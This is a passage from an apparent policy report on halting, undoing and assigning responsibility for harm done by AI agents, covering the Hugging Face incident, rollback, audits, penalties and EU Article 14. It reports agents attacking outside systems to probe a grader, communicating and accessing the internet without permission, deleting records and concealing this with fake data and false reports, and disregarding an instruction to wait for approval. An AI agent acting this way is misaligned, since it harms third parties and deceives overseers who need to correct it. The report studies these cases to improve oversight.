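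Like an agent, Knight's program acted quickly, and a routine change made it harmful when its operators had no instructions for stopping it. In other respects, trading is the easier case. Knight's program followed fixed code, so it would not have looked for a way around a block, as an agent might. Its orders all reached the market through one point, and each had a price and a quantity, so a simple check could add them up. An agent may act through email, a web browser and several accounts, and no simple total measures the harm done by a batch of misleading emails. Knight could also sell its unwanted shares and bear the loss itself, although its trades moved prices for other investors.

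### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. The agents were trying to pass the evaluation, not to harm anyone else. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that most of the agents already had the answers they needed but believed the grader would also check how they had found them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) quotes the independent investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, who thought the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the scoring worked.

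The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI began investigating only on 19 July, after an internal alert, and found the next day that its own agents were the likely cause. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved, they had already stopped working.

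Hugging Face stopped the agents on its systems, but they kept attacking OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July, when OpenAI began halting the evaluation. An agent's victim can block the agent from its systems, but usually only the deployer can stop the agent everywhere.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was, and the evaluations later resumed. As with Knight's emails, the information existed, but nobody with the power to stop the system acted on it. The detection delay in the formula should therefore run until someone with that power has received and understood a warning.

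After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. These pauses could reduce the risk of another incident, but they came too late to stop this one.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes new response rules that address the delays. The goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Knight's staff, by contrast, kept their system running while they were unsure. Still, an agent taking 20 actions a minute could complete 1,200 in the hour that the two steps allow. OpenAI is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds,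 and tools to halt all evaluations of one type at once.

OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, during the investigation OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, so even if it would have caught this incident, that is weak evidence that it would catch a different kind.

### Undoing what the agent did

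Once the agent has stopped, the simplest repair is to roll back to a saved state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's own state, such as its notes and the text it has read, from the state of the world. Software can always restore the agent's own state, but only part of the state of the world. If an agent damages files on its user's computer, restoring a backup may recover them, but it may also erase changes a colleague has made since the backup was made.

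Restoring only the agent can lead it to repeat actions. If it returns to a point before it made a payment, for example, it has no record of the payment and may make it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, lists such duplicate actions among the failures that follow a restart. According to *Agent libOS* (2026), a log kept on the agent's side isn't enough to solve this, because a guarantee about outside effects also needs a suitable mechanism for those effects, such as a way for the payment service to recognise a repeated request.

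When nobody can restore the earlier state, a compensating action may offset the effect. Database designers developed this method, known as the saga pattern, in the 1980s. It splits a long job into short steps and gives each step an action that cancels it. If a later step fails, the system runs the cancelling actions in reverse order. For example, an agent that has opened an account and moved money into it has to move the money out before closing the account.

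*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems for repairing what an AI agent has done. SagaLLM works out compensating actions while it plans the job, and STRATUS records completed actions so that a separate "undo agent" can reverse them. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the details each compensating action needs, so the repair can introduce new errors. Repair is harder when several agents work on the same records, because reversing one agent's change may disrupt work that another has based on it.

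*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by whether the system can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation before an agent takes any action of the last kind. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a similar classification that explicitly covers disclosure. An agent can delete a confidential file that it published by mistake, but people who have read the file still know what was in it.

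Reversing an agent's action often doesn't reverse other people's losses. If an agent wrongly books the last seat on a flight and cancels an hour later, the airline gets its seat back, but a traveller who bought a more expensive ticket in the meantime is still worse off. The deployer could pay her the difference if it knew who she was. But because the cancellation restores the airline's records, the deployer may think the harm has been fully repaired.

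If people can reverse 90% of the 320 actions in the earlier example, 32 remain in effect. Stopping the agent sooner usually leaves a larger share of its actions reversible.

### Whether a stop that can fail is worth having

Perez argues that the "kill switch" is a poor model for stopping agents. Several companies may control different parts of one system, a stop at one point may leave the rest running, and a capable agent may work around the stop. If the agent accepts being stopped, only the last of these problems goes away. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means for one.

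The 80% figure probably overstates how rarely people stop harmful systems, because incident registers rarely include agents that someone stopped before they did harm. Two language models also coded the incidents, and a report may not mention a stop that happened. But the concern doesn't depend on the exact percentage, because Knight and OpenAI could both halt their systems and still took too long.

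Rollback has even less support. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. These are mostly research works, so the count doesn't show how many commercial products lack rollback.

An unreliable stop can still limit the harm. If an agent would otherwise take 9,600 harmful actions over eight hours, a stop that takes effect after 16 minutes would limit it to 320. If that stop works nine times in ten, the expected number of harmful actions is 0.9 × 320 + 0.1 × 9,600 = 1,248, which is 87% fewer than with no stop.

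About three quarters of the remaining harm comes from the one case in ten where the stop fails, so making the first stop faster achieves little. Halving its delay lowers the expected total only to 1,104, while adding a second, independent stop that takes effect after an hour lowers it to 408. Credentials that expire unless someone renews them could serve as the second stop, because they work even if nobody notices a problem. However, Zhu and Wang point out that jobs that no longer check the credential can keep running after it expires. Perez also recommends a duty to maintain the means to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it, and safeguards for when the stop fails.

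Stopping an agent can limit harm that accumulates over many actions. But if the agent's first action publishes a confidential file or deletes the only copy of a record, stopping it afterward can't limit that loss, and the deployer has to rely on permissions, approval or a check before the action runs.

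## Records and responsibility after harm

Some harm remains even after people stop an agent and undo what they can. They can still find out what happened, tell those affected and decide who should pay. In the gym case, the stranger who lost a place on the waiting list seems to have got none of this. According to IBTimes UK, nothing in the account suggests that anyone told this person why the booking had disappeared.

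Having to answer for harm can also deter people from causing more, but only if records show who was responsible.

### What a record has to show

Holding someone responsible for an agent's act requires a record of who delegated what to the agent, what a person approved and on what information, what the agent did, which agent it was, and what effect the act had. In the gym case, Andrew Bird's original message would show whether he gave his agent an order or only asked a question. The record should also show that he approved nothing beforehand. The server may have logged the cancellation, but an ordinary log entry wouldn't show whether a person or an agent sent the request. Someone would have to compare the waiting list before and after the cancellation to establish its effect.

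Different parties hold these records. Bird had the messages and the software company had whatever its server logged, but the stranger, who had the most reason to complain, had neither.

A recorded approval means little without a record of what the person knew when giving it. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) imagines a record that lists 47 approvals from a user but doesn't show what resulted from them. Each approval covers one operation, but the harm lies in their combined outcome. The log should therefore keep the text that the person saw, including any summary or warning. If the request read "send a cancellation for booking 5127", a click on "yes" is poor evidence that the user agreed to cancel a stranger's booking.

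The agent should not be the only one recording what it does. Huang recounts a case in which a programming agent from Replit deleted 1,206 records of executives, invented 4,000 users to hide the damage, and falsely told the owner that the data could not be recovered. A log kept by the database would have been more reliable. Instructions also need a copy that the agent can't lose. In another of Huang's cases, a researcher at Meta told her agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her decision, but the agent lost the instruction from its memory and began deleting. A separate copy would have shown what limit she had set.

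Few organisations seem to keep such records. Huang reports that only 28% can reliably connect an agent's actions to a human sponsor, though the essay gives no details of the survey behind this figure. Complete logs collect private messages and passwords in one place, so they need access limits and a deletion date.

### Identifying the agent and the people behind it

The law does not treat an agent as a person, so a victim needs to find a person or company to hold responsible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "identity binding", which means verifying somebody's identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. The identity need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for a legal claim. An agent's actions may also involve several parties, such as the employee who uses it, the manager who reviews its work and the company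 that employs them both.

An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent, with its own user, tools and history. This matters because thousands of people may run the same model with different instructions. An ID could link sub-agents to the agent that started them and show that one agent had harmed customers of several services. Existing identifiers do this badly because a login token usually works at only one service, and an internet address may change or belong to many users at once.

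Chan and colleagues also describe oversight layers, which combine a monitor that detects when someone should step in with an interface for doing so. The approval gates and automated checks in Claude Code form such a layer. Besides preventing harm, an oversight layer can record that a user explicitly approved an action that hurt somebody else. Over time, its records also show which agents' actions people reject most often, which insurers could use to set prices.

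Oversight layers are useful even if only one company adopts them, but an agent ID helps only if the services the agent visits check for it. The gym's server did not check whose booking a request concerned, so it is unlikely to have checked for an ID. Criminals can also steal IDs or use them to find valuable targets, and requiring everyone to identify themselves could expose whistleblowers.

An ID may also carry certificates, for example that a person regularly reviews the agent's work, but a certificate's reliability depends on its issuer. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One analysis found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without it.

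Even a reliable ID tells a victim only whom to ask. Whether that person was at fault depends on the rest of the record.

### Auditing a sample

Nobody can read every log, so an auditor usually examines a sample. If the auditor picks 5% of actions at random and always recognises a harmful one, a single harmful act has a 5% chance of discovery. If the agent repeats the act 20 times, the chance that the auditor finds at least one is

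1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

If an audit checks a random 5% of an agent's actions, the agent must repeat a harmful act 59 times before the chance that the audit includes at least one instance exceeds 95%. The audit is therefore useful for finding repeated harm but likely to miss an isolated act. On average, the agent has committed 20 harmful acts by the time the audit includes one, which is too late for the first victims.

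The 64% chance of finding at least one of the 20 harmful acts falls to 40% if the auditor recognises only half of such acts. If all 20 took place in one session and the auditor reads 5% of sessions from start to finish, the chance falls to 5%, although an auditor who picks that session sees the whole pattern. Reading whole sessions is better for finding harm that builds up over many harmless-looking steps, while sampling single actions is better for finding acts that are recognisably harmful by themselves.

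Auditors can sample irreversible actions at a higher rate than others. In Anthropic's study of agent actions, about 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an auditor with time to review 500 out of 10,000 actions could examine all 80 irreversible ones and a random 420 of the others. The review rate for the others would fall only from 5%, under uniform sampling, to 4.2%. This works only if the software labels irreversible actions correctly, so the auditor should also check the random part of the sample for wrong labels.

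### How penalties replace effort

Effort used to deter some harmful acts, and a penalty can do the same. The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning in 1968, when he analysed crime as a choice between expected gains and losses. Suppose a person or firm would gain *b* from an act that costs *c* to carry out, and faces a penalty *F* with probability *π*. The penalty deters the act if

*πF* > *b* − *c*.

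Suppose an act brings a gain of £100 and carries a penalty of £1,000. If the act costs £60, the net gain is £40, and the penalty deters it as long as the probability of paying exceeds 4%. If an agent lowers the cost to £1, the net gain is £99 and the probability has to exceed 9.9%. A 5% audit rate, with every audit leading to a penalty, would be enough at the old cost but not at the new one. The authorities could instead leave the probability at 4% and raise the penalty above £2,475.

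An agent also makes it easy to repeat the act. Someone who does so 20 times gains £1,980 in total. What the 5% audit achieves then depends on what follows a discovery:

| Penalty after the audit | Expected penalty for 20 acts |
|---|---|
| £1,000 in total, however many acts the sample contains | £642 |
| £1,000 for each act in the sample | £1,000 |
| £1,000 for each of the 20 acts once the sample contains one | £12,830 |

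Only the last rule costs the person more than the £1,980 gain. That rule works only if records connect the act in the sample to the other 19, which is a strong practical argument for agent IDs. If the person had spread the acts over 20 unlinked accounts, the auditor would have seen at most a few incidents that seemed unrelated.

Raising the penalty has limits. Someone who owns only £500 can't pay £1,000, so the probability of being caught would have to reach 19.8% to deter them. Heavy penalties for small harms also seem unjust, especially if a stolen ID has led investigators to the wrong person.

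Penalties work on people and companies because they have money, liberty or a reputation to lose, and an agent has none of these. Under the cheapest-route model, a fine for Bird would have changed his agent's choice only if the agent took his losses into account. One can tell a language model about the legal consequences of an act, but Chan and colleagues point out that it is unclear how reliably the model will respond to such threats.

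The penalty has to influence the people who choose the agent's permissions and checks. They often don't want the harmful act, so they have no gain *b* from it for the penalty to outweigh. Instead, they gain the money and time they save by not supervising the agent. Supervision is worthwhile for them only if it reduces their expected penalty by more than that saving.

### Who should answer for the gym cancellation

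Australian criminal law seems hard to apply to the gym case. IBTimes UK lists three federal offences that could apply. Someone who gets into restricted data or changes it without permission faces a maximum of two years in prison, and the maximum rises to ten years for an unauthorised change that impairs data. All three require proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Bird had asked about a place in a class and learned of the cancellation afterwards. Only the program could have known beforehand, and a program cannot be prosecuted. The article reports no charges. It is a press account, not a legal opinion, and it gets Bird's final position in the queue wrong, so its reading of the law also deserves some caution.

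The requirement of knowledge protects people from prison for things they could not have foreseen. With agents, it also gives users a reason not to look at what their agents are doing. A user who reads and approves an agent's request to remove another member has the knowledge that the offence requires, while a user who has switched off all requests can truthfully say that they knew nothing about the removal.

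Civil law can avoid this problem by asking whether somebody took reasonable care. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, starts from the Learned Hand formula, which American courts often use. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of the harm times its size:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

This resembles the earlier condition for a worthwhile review, and it focuses on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The gym case has four candidate roles, and Bird fills two of them.

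The owner of the booking software could have had its server check who was cancelling, as it already did for some other operations, and the gym's members had trusted the system with their bookings. But the missing check doesn't excuse a user whose agent takes advantage of it. If the owner alone had to pay for the harm, users would have no reason to restrain their agents.

As deployer, Bird could have made the agent ask before it changed anything on the gym's system. As user, he could have worded his question more carefully, but few people would think to tell an assistant not to cancel strangers' bookings. The agent had already reported booking classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and a claimant could argue that after this warning he should have supervised it more closely.

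Anthropic, which developed the model, and Peter Steinberger, who developed OpenClaw, could have reduced the risk for every user at once through training or stricter default settings, but they couldn't know each gym's rules. They are the natural parties to hold responsible for a tendency that appears among many users, but a poor choice for a single misjudged request. Htin also warns that holding developers liable for every downstream misuse, regardless of fault, could stifle open-source projects, of which OpenClaw is one.

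Shifting responsibility to the user or deployer is worthwhile only if it changes what they do. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses an economic model of harm from false AI output and concludes that making a system's operator liable can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system. It also finds that the best rule may change as the technology develops. The model doesn't cover booking agents, but the same reasoning applies to them. A bank that has to pay for its agents' mistakes can hire reviewers, but a gym member may just pay and carry on as before.

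The stranger's difficulty is more practical, because they know the gym but have never heard of Bird, Steinberger or the software supplier. A sensible arrangement would let victims claim from the business they dealt with, which could then recover its loss from whoever was at fault. Nobody would bother to sue over a lost place in one class, though. Suing still takes enough effort to deter small claims, even though causing the harm no longer takes any.

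Easy reversal can also weaken responsibility. If the gym could restore any booking at once, users would have less reason to watch their agents, and the gym would pay for the users' carelessness. Chan and colleagues suggest treating this as an insurance problem, for example by charging the user part of the cost of each reversal.

In Europe, a proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for victims to prove such claims. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in Austria* reports that the European Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 and has not proposed a replacement. According to Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the gap is partly filled by the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt into national law by 9 December 2026. It requires companies to disclose evidence, and courts may presume that a product was defective or caused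 the harm if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut the presumption, and Htin mentions logs as one way to do so. Good records therefore also protect a developer or deployer that took proper care.

### Blaming the nearest person

The person nearest to the machine often takes the blame for a failure that others made likely. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the human operator instead protects the technology and its makers, at the operator's expense.

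One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor, and the tank from which they had to infer it stayed full. Managers had left a recurring blockage unrepaired for weeks and had cut corners on testing valves. Newspapers nonetheless blamed the accident mainly on human error.

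Elish objects that attention to the operators' mistakes hid the decisions of designers, managers and regulators. Responsibility was similarly ambiguous when a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been streaming a television programme, and prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Htin argues that her inattention was the predictable result of asking someone to watch a largely reliable system for hours. This explains her conduct more than it excuses it, but it also suggests that Uber could have foreseen the danger.

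Approval gates can expose reviewers to blame for harm involving AI. Amazon has reportedly required senior engineers to sign off on changes that less senior colleagues make with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. If such a change later causes an outage, the signature identifies one engineer, who may be sued as well as blamed, regardless of the workload the company had set. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) calls this the "liability sink" problem and explains that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue.

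*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who handles 300 of an agent's proposals a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. It argues that the reviewer's approval does not shift responsibility away from the organisation, and that a series of hasty approvals is evidence that the review was badly designed. It presents this as a proposition, because no court has yet divided responsibility between those an agent acts for and those who review it.

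In the experiment with professional testers, 86.4% approved a clearly dangerous command, which supports the proposition. A reviewer who makes the same mistake at work has done what most people would do, and whoever designed the approval gate could have expected it. Yet a rule that never blamed reviewers would give them little reason to read requests. A fairer test is whether the reviewer knew enough, could see the agent's work, and had the control and time to step in. A reviewer who met all four conditions and approved a plain request to delete a customer's records should share the responsibility. Logging what the reviewer saw and how many requests were waiting makes it possible to apply this test.

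### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. The duty falls on the provider, the Act's term for roughly what this report calls a developer. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for faults, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. Bauer adds that they must be able to stay alert to automation bias. The provider either builds the necessary measures into the system or specifies them for the deployer, who must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

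These duties don't apply yet. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education and credit, they start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I), they start on 2 August 2028. The Annex III duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but according to Bauer, an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them.

Many agents will remain outside Article 14 even then. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act doesn't define "agent" and classifies a system by its use. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, while one that answers customers' questions or writes code is usually subject to lighter rules, such as a requirement to tell people that they are dealing with AI. A personal assistant that books gym classes would presumably not be high-risk either, although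 it can harm a stranger.

Article 14 is an awkward fit for the agents it does cover. Gardhouse and colleagues object that it assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens, and can stop and reverse its actions. An agent that takes hundreds of actions a minute, some of them irreversible, satisfies neither assumption. Huang adds that Article 14 doesn't specify whether oversight should concern single operations or their combined outcome, so a company might comply by having someone approve 47 commands without considering what they do together.

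One can also read Article 14 as a demanding test rather than a naive description. If people can't oversee a high-risk agent, the provider has to slow it down, hold its irreversible actions for approval, or keep it off the market. Nannini and colleagues use this reasoning to conclude that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. A recruitment agent that waits for a person to confirm its rejections could probably comply.

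The division of duties between providers and deployers is a more serious weakness. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that deployers have no clear duty to implement the oversight measures that providers specify. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) finds a similar mismatch, since the provider must make overseers aware of automation bias, but the bias arises at the deployer. The deployer also decides whether a reviewer receives 30 cases a day or 300, and interface design cannot make up for a workload that no reviewer could handle.

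Htin raises a "liability sponge" objection to laws of this kind, including Article 14. He argues that a law demanding a task people can't reliably perform makes failure inevitable and provides someone to take the blame. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, adds that regulators can easily verify that a company has appointed and trained an overseer, but not that this person could overrule the system when it is wrong. In one study he cites, 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. A company could therefore have every required document and still have an overseer who catches few of the system's errors.

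The objection is stronger against this kind of compliance than against the text of Article 14, which requires the provider to make oversight possible and doesn't say that the overseer is liable. If an overseer never had the means to intervene, that is evidence that somebody else broke the rules. The overseer's ability is also easier to verify than Bauer suggests. Deployers can plant harmful cases and count how many the overseer stops, and regulators could ask for the results.

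Htin would put duties on the companies instead. Deployers would have to design the reviewer's role around human abilities, for example by having judges record their reasoning before they see a computer's risk score. If nobody could explain a harm, courts would presume the developer was negligent unless it showed that it had followed a recognised process for managing risk. The first proposal addresses the workload problem directly. The second would have done little in the gym case, where the cause was clear. A developer can also follow a recognised process and still release an agent that oversteps.

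### How soon the affected party hears

People who don't know about a harm can't limit it or seek redress, and they may not find out for months. OpenAI's agents accessed a government Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI became aware of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

Two delays make up the 84 days. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to become aware of the access, depending on when in August it did so, and then between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. Better logs and alerts can shorten the first delay, while the second depends on what the company decides or what the law requires. OpenAI may have spent some of the second delay establishing what had happened, which is reasonable up to a point, but a company can send a short early warning before a full report. The 30-minute target in OpenAI's new response rules applies to notifying its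 own staff.

A legal deadline for notification works better if it runs from the moment a company becomes aware of an incident and the company also has a duty to monitor for incidents. Without that duty, the company gains time by not looking, much as a user gains a defence by not reading approval requests. If the deadline runs from the incident itself, even a careful company may miss it.

The affected party may be the first to notice the harm. Chan and colleagues propose systems through which people and other agents could report incidents, partly because no intermediary monitors agents that people run on their own computers. Such a system would need to filter out false reports, which agents can also write in large numbers.

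### When accountability grows more slowly than action

Even a well-designed system of records, audits and appeals can fail to keep up with the agents it covers. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes this lag, in which AI increases the number of decisions affecting people faster than institutions can expand their means of answering for them. An additional automated decision may cost almost nothing, but a person has to attend to each one that is disputed.

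PXDX, a claims system at the American health insurer Cigna, reportedly let company doctors deny claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, while patients who disagreed had to appeal. A doctor formally made each decision, but at that speed this is hard to distinguish from nobody making it. One doctor working at that rate can deny 3,000 claims an hour. If 1% of those patients appeal and each appeal takes half an hour to review, an hour of denials creates 15 hours of review work. Appealing also takes effort from patients, many of whom are ill, so a low appeal rate wouldn't show that the denials were right.

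Stanford Law School proposes to measure the lag by "accountability elasticity", or how much the capacity to explain, intervene, hear challenges and correct mistakes grows as the system's operations grow. If an insurer doubles the number of claims it decides and expands its capacity for appeals by 20%, the elasticity is 0.2. The lower the figure, the faster the lag widens. The proposal includes no data on any institution, and it is unclear how to combine explanation, intervention and correction in one number. It is more useful to ask how much each of them would grow if use of the system grew a hundredfold.

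Audits deter less when an agent takes more actions but the auditor examines the same number. An auditor who examines 50 out of 1,000 actions covers 5% of them, so the penalty would have to exceed £1,980 to deter a single act with a net gain of £99. If the agent takes 100,000 actions and the auditor still examines 50, coverage falls to 0.05% and the penalty would have to exceed £198,000.

However, some parts of oversight can grow more slowly than others. If 5% of an agent's decisions are wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 92% chance of including at least one error, whether the agent has made 1,000 decisions or 100,000. A small audit team can therefore discover a widespread fault in a large system, although it can't give each affected person a hearing. An insurer that denies 100 times as many claims might still find a faulty rule by auditing 50 decisions, but if patients appeal at the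 same rate, it needs 100 times as many hours to hear their appeals.
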